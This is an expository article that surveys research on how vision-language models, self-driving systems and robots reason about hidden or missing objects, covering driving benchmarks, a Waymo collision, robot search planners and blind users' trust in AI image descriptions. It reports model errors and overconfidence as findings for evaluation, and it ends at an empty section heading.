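A careful driver slows down when passing a parked van near a school, even if nobody is in sight, because a child might step out from behind it. A driving system that reported only visible objects would describe the street as clear. That report would contain no hallucination, but a car relying on it could be going too fast to stop if a child stepped out.

If a van hides enough space for a person, the image supports the inference that a pedestrian may be behind it. It doesn't support the claim that one is there, because the same image is also compatible with scenes where no one is. Suppose, for illustration, that one van in 500 hides a pedestrian who is about to step out. Slowing down for every van is still sensible, because it takes a few seconds and a collision could kill. But a system that asserted this of every van would be wrong 499 times out of 500, and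 a car that acted on the assertion would stop and wait for people who weren't there.

The weaker claim also has a drawback, because it applies to almost every parked vehicle, hedge and corner. In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) point out that planning software that treats every hidden space as occupied can stop a car from moving in dense traffic. They wanted VLMs to identify the hidden road users that matter most to where the car is going.

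### How much a hidden road user would change the plan

To find those road users, they used a measure called planning KL-divergence (PKL). Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, devised it to score object detectors, because failing to detect a car braking just ahead is much worse than failing to detect a parked one in the distance. For hidden road users, it works as follows:

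1. A neural network, the planner, learns from recorded drives. Given a map and the positions of nearby road users, it estimates how likely the car is to be at each spot on a grid at each moment of the next four seconds.
2. The planner makes this estimate with every road user included, even the hidden ones.
3. It makes the estimate again with only the visible ones.
4. Software measures how much the two estimates differ at each moment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adds up the results.

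Putting one hidden road user back at a time shows how much of the difference that road user accounts for.

In a simplified case, the planner has only two possible plans, carrying on and slowing down. If it gives slowing down a 10% chance when it has only the visible road users, and 80% when it also has a pedestrian behind the van, the divergence is 1.36. If the hidden road user is instead a car at the back of a car park, and including it raises the chance of slowing down only from 10% to 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

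Philion and colleagues found that when PKL and standard measures disagreed about which detection errors were worse, people sided with PKL 79% of the time. But PKL has several limits. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) notes that the planner may lack information about whether the car is meant to turn left or right at a junction. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives a case in which falsely detected objects seriously disrupted planning but hardly affected PKL. PKL also measures any change of plan, not only changes that avoid danger. And because the planner is trained on real drives, in which drivers couldn't react to people they couldn't see, it may underrate some hidden pedestrians.

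### What the models had to report

Chahe and colleagues applied PKL to nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. They counted a road user as hidden if less than 40% of the box around it was visible, so many of the road users they counted may be partly in view. They then selected the 1,000 training scenes and 250 test scenes where hidden road users would change the plan most.

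For each scene, a model received pictures from six cameras at three moments over two seconds. It had to identify the kind of hidden road user, what was hiding it and the type of occlusion. It also had to give the visual cue that suggested the road user, the camera that showed the cue, and the road user's likely action, direction from the car and priority (high, medium or low), with an explanation.

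Without fine-tuning, the best model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which averaged 44.0% on the seven fields with fixed options. After fine-tuning on the training scenes, the best was InternVL3.5-14B, with 59.4%. A fine-tuned Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters averaged 47.8%, higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B without fine-tuning.

Part of this gain comes from learning which answers are common. Several models have exactly the accuracy and F1 score that repeating a single answer would produce, which reveals how often that answer was right:

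| Field | Always the same answer | Best untrained model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of visual cue | 71.2% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Type of occlusion | 49.6% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| Priority | 54.8% | 36.4% | 55.6% |

(The two model columns are for the models with the best overall averages.)

Priority matters most for deciding where to slow down. The highest priority score of any fine-tuned model was 57.6%, which with 250 test scenes is not clearly better than the 54.8% a model would get by always giving the same priority level. Fine-tuning did help models identify the kind of road user, with InternVL3.5-14B rising from 32.8% to 74.0%.

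The answers treated as correct may also be wrong. GPT-5 generated them after being given the hidden road user's true class and position, so the priority in each answer is GPT-5's estimate, not the PKL ranking. Without that information, some of the cues it listed might not have led anyone to suspect a hidden road user.

Training on scenes chosen by PKL raised InternVL3.5-8B's average to 56.5%, compared with 42.9% when the hidden road users were chosen at random. But the test scenes were also chosen by PKL, so the matching training set was likely to have some advantage.

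### Streets with nobody behind the van

Every scene in this benchmark contains a hidden road user, and "none" is not among the options, so a model never has to decide whether anyone is hidden. The benchmark would not penalize a model that named a hidden pedestrian in every picture of a parked van, but on the street in the earlier illustration that model would give 499 false alarms for every correct one. Fine-tuning on these scenes could encourage this behavior. A fairer test would add scenes in which similar vans hide nobody, and would ask how likely it is that a road user is hidden instead of which one is there.

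Other research suggests that false alarms are a problem. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested hazard alerts based on the image-text matching model CLIP. The best version raised an alert in every clip with a hazard, but also in 30% of ordinary clips. If one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, there would be about 30 false alerts for each true one.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, studied hazards that can be inferred from indirect clues, such as an obstacle that makes the car in front brake. They collected 523 driving scenarios and marked when the first clue appeared and when the hazard came into view. The median gap was 1.63 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 22 metres. Models received only frames from before the hazard was visible, and another model graded their answers from 0 to 1.

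| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Avoiding unsupported hazards | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Recommending a good action | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The recommended actions improved much more than the identification of hazards. A model can evidently give good advice for a bad reason, such as slowing down because of a cyclist that isn't there. On the grading scale, 0.33 meant "weakly correct", so even the trained model's hazard claims were mostly unsupported. However, the grader had access to the outcome and may have marked down sensible warnings about hazards that didn't appear. Because every scenario ended in a real hazard, the action scores can't show how often the model would brake when there was no hazard.

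Models also tend to treat possible hazards as present ones. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the main hazard in 500 Bangladeshi road scenes as immediate or latent (one that might develop later). A bus that blocks the view ahead is a typical latent hazard. The annotators chose "latent" for 404 scenes, so always giving that answer would have scored 80.8%. The three open models tested scored between 1.6% and 12.4%. One of them, MiniCPM-V-4.6, never answered "latent" and called every hazard either immediate or both immediate and latent. The boundary is hard to judge from a single picture, and only one student labelled each scene before review, but disagreement over borderline cases can't explain scores that low.

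Some tests penalize cautious answers. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) covered up to a quarter of each street photograph and asked whether it was safe to proceed. They counted noncommittal answers as failures, although "I can't tell" may be the best reply when that much of the view is missing. They also checked for omitted pedestrians against the complete photograph, so a model could fail for not mentioning someone who was entirely covered.

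### Scores on black pictures

A warning about a hidden road user is useful only if it depends on the street in view. DriveBench, a benchmark by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether driving answers depend on the picture at all. The researchers gave 12 VLMs questions about road scenes with clear pictures, with 15 kinds of damage such as fog and water on the lens, and with completely black pictures. These are the results on multiple-choice questions about how a road user was moving:

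| Model | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Four of the seven models kept their scores, as might be expected, since models in other fields also answer without images. But their scores could not have fallen far. LLaVA-1.5 always answered "going ahead", and its score suggests that this answer was right about half the time. If so, even the best model scored only about 10 points higher with images than it would have by always giving that answer. People scored 93.3% with clear pictures. The questions also named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which helped models guess.

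The large drops may be a better sign than the steady scores. With three options, random guessing would get about 33%, so Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B probably declined to answer many of the questions about black pictures, which would have counted as wrong. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect with damaged pictures. When the question mentioned the damage, many models became less accurate, partly because they more often answered that they couldn't tell what was happening. Without that prompt, their answers seldom mentioned the damage.

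### Leaning towards yes or no

The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover only 520 pictures, so they are far from independent. Software generated the correct answers from existing labels.

| Model | All weather questions | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Hazard questions at junctions |
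|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 56.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 38.1% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 47.7% |
| Moondream-2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% |

(The first three columns of figures are for questions about driving in bad weather.)

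PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall score, but SmolVLM answered "no" to more than half of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". When the question is whether the driver should slow down, a wrong "no" is more dangerous than a wrong "yes". Moondream tends to err toward "yes", so it would give more needless warnings.

All six models scored at least 78% at recognising what was at a junction, but all except InternVL3 were much worse at judging the hazards there. InternVL3's result shows that not all small models have this weakness.

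The wording of a question could reverse a safety judgement. On negated versions of the weather questions, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would score 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73%. Models may therefore answer "Is it unsafe to pass the van?" less reliably than "Is it safe to pass the van?"

The researchers also replaced the pictures with blank ones. In the cases they examined closely, some models still gave confident driving advice based on general safety rules, while others refused inconsistently. The main test required a "Yes" or "No" answer, so a model that followed the instructions could not point out that the picture was blank.

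In another test, the researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. Moondream changed only 13% of its answers and PaliGemma 39%. Bad weather doesn't change the correct answer to every question, so a higher figure isn't always better, but Moondream's is low enough to suggest that it took little account of the weather.

### Confidence when the view gets worse

If a model's confidence fell as its view got worse, a car could slow down whenever the model was unsure. In October 2026, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested whether confidence falls in this way in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using five models with up to 10 billion parameters. They added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens to pictures from four sets of driving questions.

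One of their measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a model that is consistently overconfident, adding this gap to the accuracy gives its average confidence. On questions about nuScenes scenes, that calculation gives:

| Model and view | Accuracy | Average confidence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, clear | 42.1% | 92% |
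| Qwen3.5-9B, glare | 29.5% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, patches on the lens | 40.9% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, clear | 38.0% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, glare | 29.8% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, patches on the lens | 36.3% | 93% |

Glare reduced Qwen's correct answers by almost a third but did not lower its confidence, so a rule to slow down when confidence fell would not have been triggered.

The researchers also tried a separate uncertainty score that accounts for how much the picture contributed to the answer. For Gemma, the probability that this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one fell from 0.64 on clear pictures to 0.55 with glare (0.5 is chance). On questions from French driving theory tests, none of the models exceeded 0.57 even with clear pictures, so the score had little reliability to lose in bad conditions.

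The patches on the lens had only a small effect on Qwen and Gemma, but this is little evidence of how the models would handle hidden pedestrians. The patches were in random positions, so they often missed whatever the question was about, whereas a parked van hides exactly the place where a pedestrian might step out.

### Cars on public roads

Most of these results concern open models, many of them small. Size matters in a car because the model must answer quickly. Chahe and colleagues report that their fine-tuned Qwen models took 47 to 79 milliseconds per scene. GPT-4o is commercial, but it is a general-purpose model from 2024. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 is the closest to a production system, and Mammen and colleagues included it because of its production-oriented design. Its accuracy on the nuScenes questions fell from 50.0% to 43.6% with patches on the lens, but they did not test it by letting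 it drive. None of these studies measured how a car in public service responds to hidden road users.

A collision in January 2026 provides some direct evidence. A Waymo automated car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, it was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The SUV was therefore the only visibility problem.

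Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, that the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. That describes good detection of a visible pedestrian. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough earlier in its approach, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around.

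Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed mattered. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Here it fell by 17² − 6², or 253. A car that began braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped by the place of contact, so slowing by little more than 1 mph before the child appeared might have prevented the collision. From 25 mph, the car would still have been doing about 19 mph there.

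The car may still have allowed for a hidden child, because 17 mph may already have been a reduced speed. A single collision also can't show how well Waymo's cars usually handle places where someone could be hidden. Judging that would take driving logs that record how the cars approach parked vans, including the many with nobody behind them, because crash reports leave out the times when a car slowed and nobody stepped out.

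## Robots acting in partly hidden scenes

A robot in a workshop usually has time to check a guess about a hidden object, whereas a car can't stop to look behind every parked van. If the robot is fetching a fire extinguisher and infers that it is probably behind a door frame, it can look there first and test the guess before relying on it. For choosing where to look, the guess only has to be better than searching at random. Relying on the guess becomes risky when the robot closes its gripper where it expects the extinguisher to be without looking first.

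### Guesses that direct a search

Singha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-TAMP*, built a planner for a robot arm that has to find an object, such as a soup can, on a cluttered shelf. It works in a loop:

1. Software scatters many candidate positions for the can over the places where it could physically be. Each position has a weight, which is its current probability, and all the weights start out equal.
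2. A VLM ranks the visible objects by how likely they are to be hiding the can. The top object scores 1, the next 0.1, then 0.05 and 0.02. Software raises or lowers the weight of each position according to the score of the object in front of it, but never to zero.
3. Software puts an imaginary can, the "ghost target", at the position with the highest weight in a simulated copy of the shelf. A generative model fills in plausible shapes for the parts the camera hasn't seen.
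4. The planner compares strategies in this copy, such as looking from another angle or first moving a box aside. A strategy costs more if it needs more arm movement or leaves the ghost target poorly visible.
5. The robot carries out the cheapest strategy. If it doesn't find the can, software updates the weights and the loop starts again.

The update after a failed look is:

**new weight = old weight × (1 − p × v)**

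Here p is the probability of detecting the can when it is visible, and v is how visible that position was. If p is 0.9, a position in clear view keeps a tenth of its weight, while one behind a box keeps all of it. Software then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which makes the positions still hidden more likely.

To measure what the VLM adds, the researchers simulated 30 scenes with separate groups of cylinders, cubes and pyramids. They hid a small target in the group that matched its shape and allowed 20 rounds of replanning.

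| VLM | Named the right group | Target found | Rounds of replanning | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.3% | 6.30 | 3.90 |
| MiniCPM-V | 53.3% | 83.3% | 4.87 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.3% | 93.3% | 3.50 | 1.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.7% | 93.3% | 2.63 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 1.40 | 0.40 |

MiniCPM-V named the wrong group in 14 of the 30 scenes, so a robot that took its answers as fact would have failed in those scenes. The searching robot failed in only 5 scenes, the same number as without a VLM, but it needed fewer rounds with the VLM.

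The scenes suited the VLM because the target was always among objects of the same shape. Common sense is less useful where people leave things anywhere, and *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) reports that searches guided by common sense struggle with unusual arrangements. On a real robot with everyday objects, Qwen3-VL-32B cut the average planning time from 232 to 158.5 seconds, but Singha and colleagues ran only four trials.

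They argue that a wrong preference from the VLM delays the search but doesn't rule out the true position. That holds for a single judgement, but their published formula applies the VLM's scores again after every look. If the VLM kept naming the same wrong group, its scores could therefore outweigh the evidence from several failed looks.

The robot can also fail when the model's guess is correct. In another version, the planner chose the strategy with the fewest steps, so it never moved anything out of the way. It failed in 8 of the 30 scenes even though Gemini had named the right group every time.

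### Searching a real room

In *Knowing Where to Look*, Agarwal, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on a two-armed robot in an office of about six by five metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how likely each drawer, cabinet or pile was to contain or hide the target, and software combined these estimates with a 3D map of what the robot had already seen. The robot retrieved the target in 14 of 16 trials, compared with 8 for a search based on geometry alone and 7 for a planner that let a language model choose each step.

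Software combines Gemini's estimates from several views and caps each one at 99.9%, so no single estimate is decisive. Two estimates of 80% combine to give 94%, which is right only if they are independent. The robot must move or turn by a minimum amount before a new estimate counts. But if the 80% comes from general knowledge that offices keep tape in drawers, an estimate from a second angle adds little new information.

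Both of the robot's failures involved a glue bottle on the floor beside a drawer. Gemini's estimates did not favor that spot, and the hidden space there was small, so the robot kept searching larger, more plausible places first. Wrong guesses delay a search, and because each trial had a 15-minute limit, a long enough delay counted as a failure. The language-model planner also mistook an orange textbook, seen from a distance, for a snack box, and the robot picked it up.

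### Acting on a partial view

Many robots have no separate search stage and instead run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well such models perform when something blocks the camera.

They started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Software placed an extra object between the main camera and something the robot needed to see, then replayed the original demonstration to confirm that the task was still possible. Of the 2,000 resulting tasks, 900 partly hide the object to be moved, 750 the destination and 350 both. The severity of each occlusion is:

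**severity = (full area − visible area) ÷ full area**

Severity is the fraction of an object's pixels that the occluder hides. If a bowl covers 4,000 pixels in the original picture and only 1,000 remain visible once the occluder is added, the severity is 0.75. The lowest quarter of severities in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks counts as light and the highest quarter as heavy, so a severity of 0.5 is light in two groups and medium in the other two.

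These are the success rates with only the main camera:

| Model | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIM (imagines a second view) | 90.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 91.3% | 35.4% |
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
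| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

Hiding the destination reduced success much less than hiding the object, probably because a gripper has to close in exactly the right place to pick up an object but can put a bowl down almost anywhere in a drawer. Success generally fell as occlusion became more severe. In the group of tasks that vary the goal, several models' success rates collapsed under heavy occlusion.

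Most of the drop in success seems to come from what the main camera couldn't see. Adding a real second view from a camera on the robot's wrist raised success by 22 to 46 points on the occluded tasks, compared with 2 to 8 on the originals. The extra objects could also have caused failures by getting in the robot's way or making the scene unfamiliar.

### Whether an imagined view is evidence

VIM, the researchers' own model, has no wrist camera. It generates an image of what a wrist camera would show, then uses that image and the real camera image to choose the robot's movements. It scored about 8 points higher than UniVLA, which has the same underlying model. With a real wrist view it reached 74.0%, so the generated view closed roughly half the gap between UniVLA and that result.

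Even so, an imagined view contains no new evidence about the scene, because VIM computes it from the main camera's picture and the instruction. Whatever it shows of areas hidden from that camera is a guess, as when an image generator fills in a hidden gauge.

The imagined view can still help. It may help the model use information in the main picture that it would otherwise ignore, like the distance information hidden inside the models in Zhou's excavator study. It may also supply a prior about where things usually are.

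LIBERO-Occ can't separate these effects, and a model can score well on it by relying on the prior. Each group has only ten basic tasks, repeated from 50 slightly different starting positions, so a picture of the typical layout will usually be about right. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows that a robot can fail when the layout changes. After researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene, the robot still made its grasping motion where the bottle normally stood. Moving the hidden objects in LIBERO-Occ to unusual places would show how much of VIM's gain depends on the typical layout.

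A poor imagined view can be worse than none. VIM succeeded in 36% of tasks in a smaller test when it was trained without the first stage, which teaches it to generate the second view, compared with 55% for UniVLA. In *FlowBench* (2026), a model that pictured the outcome of a movement before answering questions about it scored 50.7%, compared with 55.7% when it answered directly. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found no further gain beyond two imagined views, and accuracy eventually fell as rendering errors built up.

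Relying on imagined shapes is safer in Imagine-TAMP's planner because it uses them only to compare strategies. The robot still has to see the can it is looking for before the can counts as found.

### Plans that include missing objects

Sometimes the object isn't there at all. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 models household tasks, mostly with a written list of the objects in the scene, so poor vision couldn't explain the errors. They then deleted objects that the task required. These are the shares of missing objects that still appeared in the models' plans in one of two simulated environments:

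| Model | Some needed objects missing | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% |

Rates were much lower in the other environment, where the instructions were closer to the individual steps. A plan that leaves out the missing object can still be wrong. In a bathroom with no washing machine, one model responded to "Turn on washing machine" by planning to turn on the shower.

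*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with photographs. In 1,250 cases, the instruction named an object that wasn't in the picture. GPT-5.4 declined to act in 10.4% of these cases, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 31.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 75.2%.

An object missing from one picture may still be in the room, so offering to look for it is sensible. The grading was unclear about whether such offers counted as declining. The instructions told the grading model to count "I would first scan the area" as declining, but the researchers' analysis of failures includes plans to scan a desk for a note and then pick it up. GPT-5.4 gave 287 such answers across all the benchmark's kinds of instruction. Even if every one concerned a missing object and deserved credit, its rate would rise only to 33%. In another 430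 cases it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box.

When the prompt explicitly allowed models to decline, GPT-5.4 Mini declined 88.3% of a sample of 1,000 instructions, up from 15.4%. But the benchmark contained only instructions that models should decline, so the result doesn't show how often the prompted model would refuse feasible tasks.

Many VLA models can output only movements, so they can't say when an instruction is impossible to follow. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLA models with instructions naming objects that were absent or impossible to identify. On average, the robots still completed the original task with the usual object in 64% of attempts, compared with 90% when the instruction was valid. Asking the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help, and it made two of them much worse at valid tasks.

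These robots may not have inferred that the named object was present. In LIBERO-PRO, a robot made nearly the same movements when its instruction was replaced with "xxx", which suggests it was repeating a memorised routine.

### Looking before planning

In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) separated searching from cooking. They asked a robot to make chicken soup with salt, pepper and carrot in a simulated kitchen that had no carrot. During the search, the robot could open doors and pick things up, but not cook, sprinkle or heat anything. A VLM then reviewed the pictures from the search and chose whether to start cooking, look further or stop.

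Stopping counted as correct only after the robot had inspected all four places where a carrot could have been. With the extra stage, the robot using GPT-5.5 stopped correctly in 95% of runs, compared with 15% when the prompt only told the model to explore and to stop if the task was impossible. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 80% and 25%. Each rate comes from 20 runs. With the extra stage, the robot stopped needlessly in one of 80 runs where the soup could be made.

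The search has to be thorough. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the kitchen contains a carrot and that, if it does, the carrot is equally likely to be in any of the four places. After three of them turn out to be empty, there is still a 69% chance that it is in the fourth.

Robots that can report an object missing often do so too early. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to go to a room in a scanned building and report whether an object was there. Agents trained on example routes tended to answer "not found" before they had searched the room properly. The best system scored 6.1 out of 100, although the measure is strict because it multiplies whether the agent reached the room, whether it decided correctly, how much of the room it saw and how efficiently it searched.

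Most wrong guesses do little harm if the robot is limited in the first stage to actions it can undo. If the carrot isn't in the fridge, the robot has lost only the time it took to open the door, whereas a robot that had started cooking would have made soup that didn't match the instruction. In a real kitchen, even searching has risks, since a robot that reaches behind a box can knock over something hidden from every camera.

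The robot also has to keep track of what it has checked. When Tanaka and colleagues asked only for chicken soup, Gemini usually opened the left side of the cabinet first and found the salt. It then sometimes treated the whole cabinet as searched and never opened the right side, where the pepper was.

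## Deciding when to rely on a description

A robot that expects to find pepper in a cabinet can open the door and look, but many people who use a VLM can't check its answers that way. Blind people photograph a bottle or a room because they can't see it, and a supervisor who reads an automated site report may never look at the photographs it is based on. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes this as a fundamental problem for blind and low-vision users, who can't independently confirm what an AI tool tells them. They have to decide how far to trust each description, which depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

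### How blind users catch mistakes

*Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports interviews with 26 blind and low-vision people about how they check AI description tools. Many use touch or hearing, or test a tool on things they already know. One app suggested that a package contained ice pops or ice cream bars, but the user could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another participant asked Be My AI, a description service built on GPT-4, for the extension number of a work phone, then dialled the number and reached the school counsellor.

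A third participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant's explanation was essentially that it names things that usually appear together: "if there's a tequila, there must be another tequila next to it". In an unfamiliar bar, the participant couldn't have told the invented bottles from the real ones from the description alone.

These checks miss many errors. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind people used a phone app to identify 15 household products, then did so again. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its mistakes, and they were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label. They did no better the second time. Handling the products still helped, since about one in four of the app's labels was wrong, compared with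 about one in seven of the labels participants accepted. People can tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes by touch, but they can't tell Coke from Diet Coke that way.

That app gave only a short label, whereas a VLM can make many claims at once. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's opening descriptions contained nothing invented in 91.8% of cases, but each was only a sentence long, and about 22% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. People ask follow-up questions about the details they need, so an accurate opening description gives them little reason to trust the answers that follow.

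*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an early analysis of 60 entries from the study. It reports that participants trusted the app in high-stakes situations, such as getting advice on medical doses, even though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

Other blind users are more cautious about trusting AI when more is at stake. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would not fully trust AI about medicine, but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Some participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) turned to sighted people for help with medication.

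Confident wording can undermine this caution. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Gemini's answers expressed uncertainty about poor pictures less often than answers from GPT-4V or human experts, but blind and low-vision evaluators trusted them. Sighted evaluators who had the pictures rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) reports that blind users often blame their own photograph rather than the model when a low-stakes answer turns out to be wrong. Discovering a mistake may therefore not make them more careful.

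### Showing how answers vary

Most platforms give blind users neither confidence ratings nor alternative descriptions, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025). In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested whether alternatives would help. They collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen blind participants then looked for unreliable claims in a single description, a list of all nine, or a combined version that showed where the models agreed and disagreed.

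| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, and false alarms did not become a larger share of the claims they flagged. But part of the increase comes from nine descriptions containing more mistakes than one. The counts also don't show what share of the mistakes participants caught. The fall in perceived reliability was probably justified, since Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pictures. With easy pictures, the same fall would mean that people trusted the descriptions too little.

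Participants relied on disagreement between descriptions for about 95% of the claims they flagged in the two versions with alternatives. This sometimes misled them. One participant flagged a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. More seriously, a mistake shared by all nine descriptions would appear in the list of agreements, which another participant felt "pretty secure" about.

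### When a claim is worth acting on

The cost of each kind of mistake determines how sure someone needs to be. Let L be the loss from relying on an object that isn't there, and *l* the loss from ignoring one that is. If the probability that the object is there is p, relying on it costs (1 − p) × L on average and ignoring it costs p × *l*. Relying on it is therefore the better choice when:

**p > L ÷ (L + *l*)**

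Suppose someone is deciding whether to rely on the fire extinguisher behind the door frame. If a fire starts, running to the wrong object would be 19 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip to an extinguisher farther away. L is then 19 and *l* is 1, so the bar is 95%. The red cylinder's 75% is well below that. The average loss would be 4.75 from relying on it and 0.75 from ignoring it.

Looking again is usually a third option. A look that settles the question is worthwhile if the loss from looking is less than the smaller average loss of the other two options, here 0.75. If the probability were 99%, relying on the extinguisher would bring an average loss of only 0.19, so the loss from a second look would have to be very small.

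With the same strip visible, it can be right to act on the less likely candidate. For someone about to weld nearby, the serious mistake is to ignore a gas cylinder that is there. The two losses are reversed, so the threshold for acting falls to 5%. The chance of a gas cylinder is 25%, so the welder should treat the object as one, although nobody should rely on it as a fire extinguisher. For the can of Coke or Pepsi, the two mistakes are about equally bad and the threshold is 50%, so the more likely answer is good enough.

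The rule also applies to the parked van that hides a pedestrian one time in 500. Slowing down is worthwhile if a collision is more than 499 times as bad as a needless delay, and it clearly is.

The probability p that a claim is right is hard to estimate. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute because it often stays high when the view is bad. It would be better to use how often similar claims about similar photographs have proved right, but most users have only the model's average accuracy.

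### Average accuracy and the claim in question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

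Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Someone who relies on such a model once a day has a 40% chance of getting no wrong answers in a month.

The mistakes were also unevenly spread. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text and symbols. An average can hide a weak area like this. Suppose 90% of a model's claims about workshop photographs concern things in plain view, and 99% of those are right. The other 10% concern partly hidden things, and 79% of those are right. The model's overall accuracy is then 97%, which is above the 95% bar even though its claims about partly hidden things fall far below it.

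The benchmark doesn't measure the error rate for everyday use, or for hidden objects in particular. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than typical easy ones.

### Six checks on a doubtful claim

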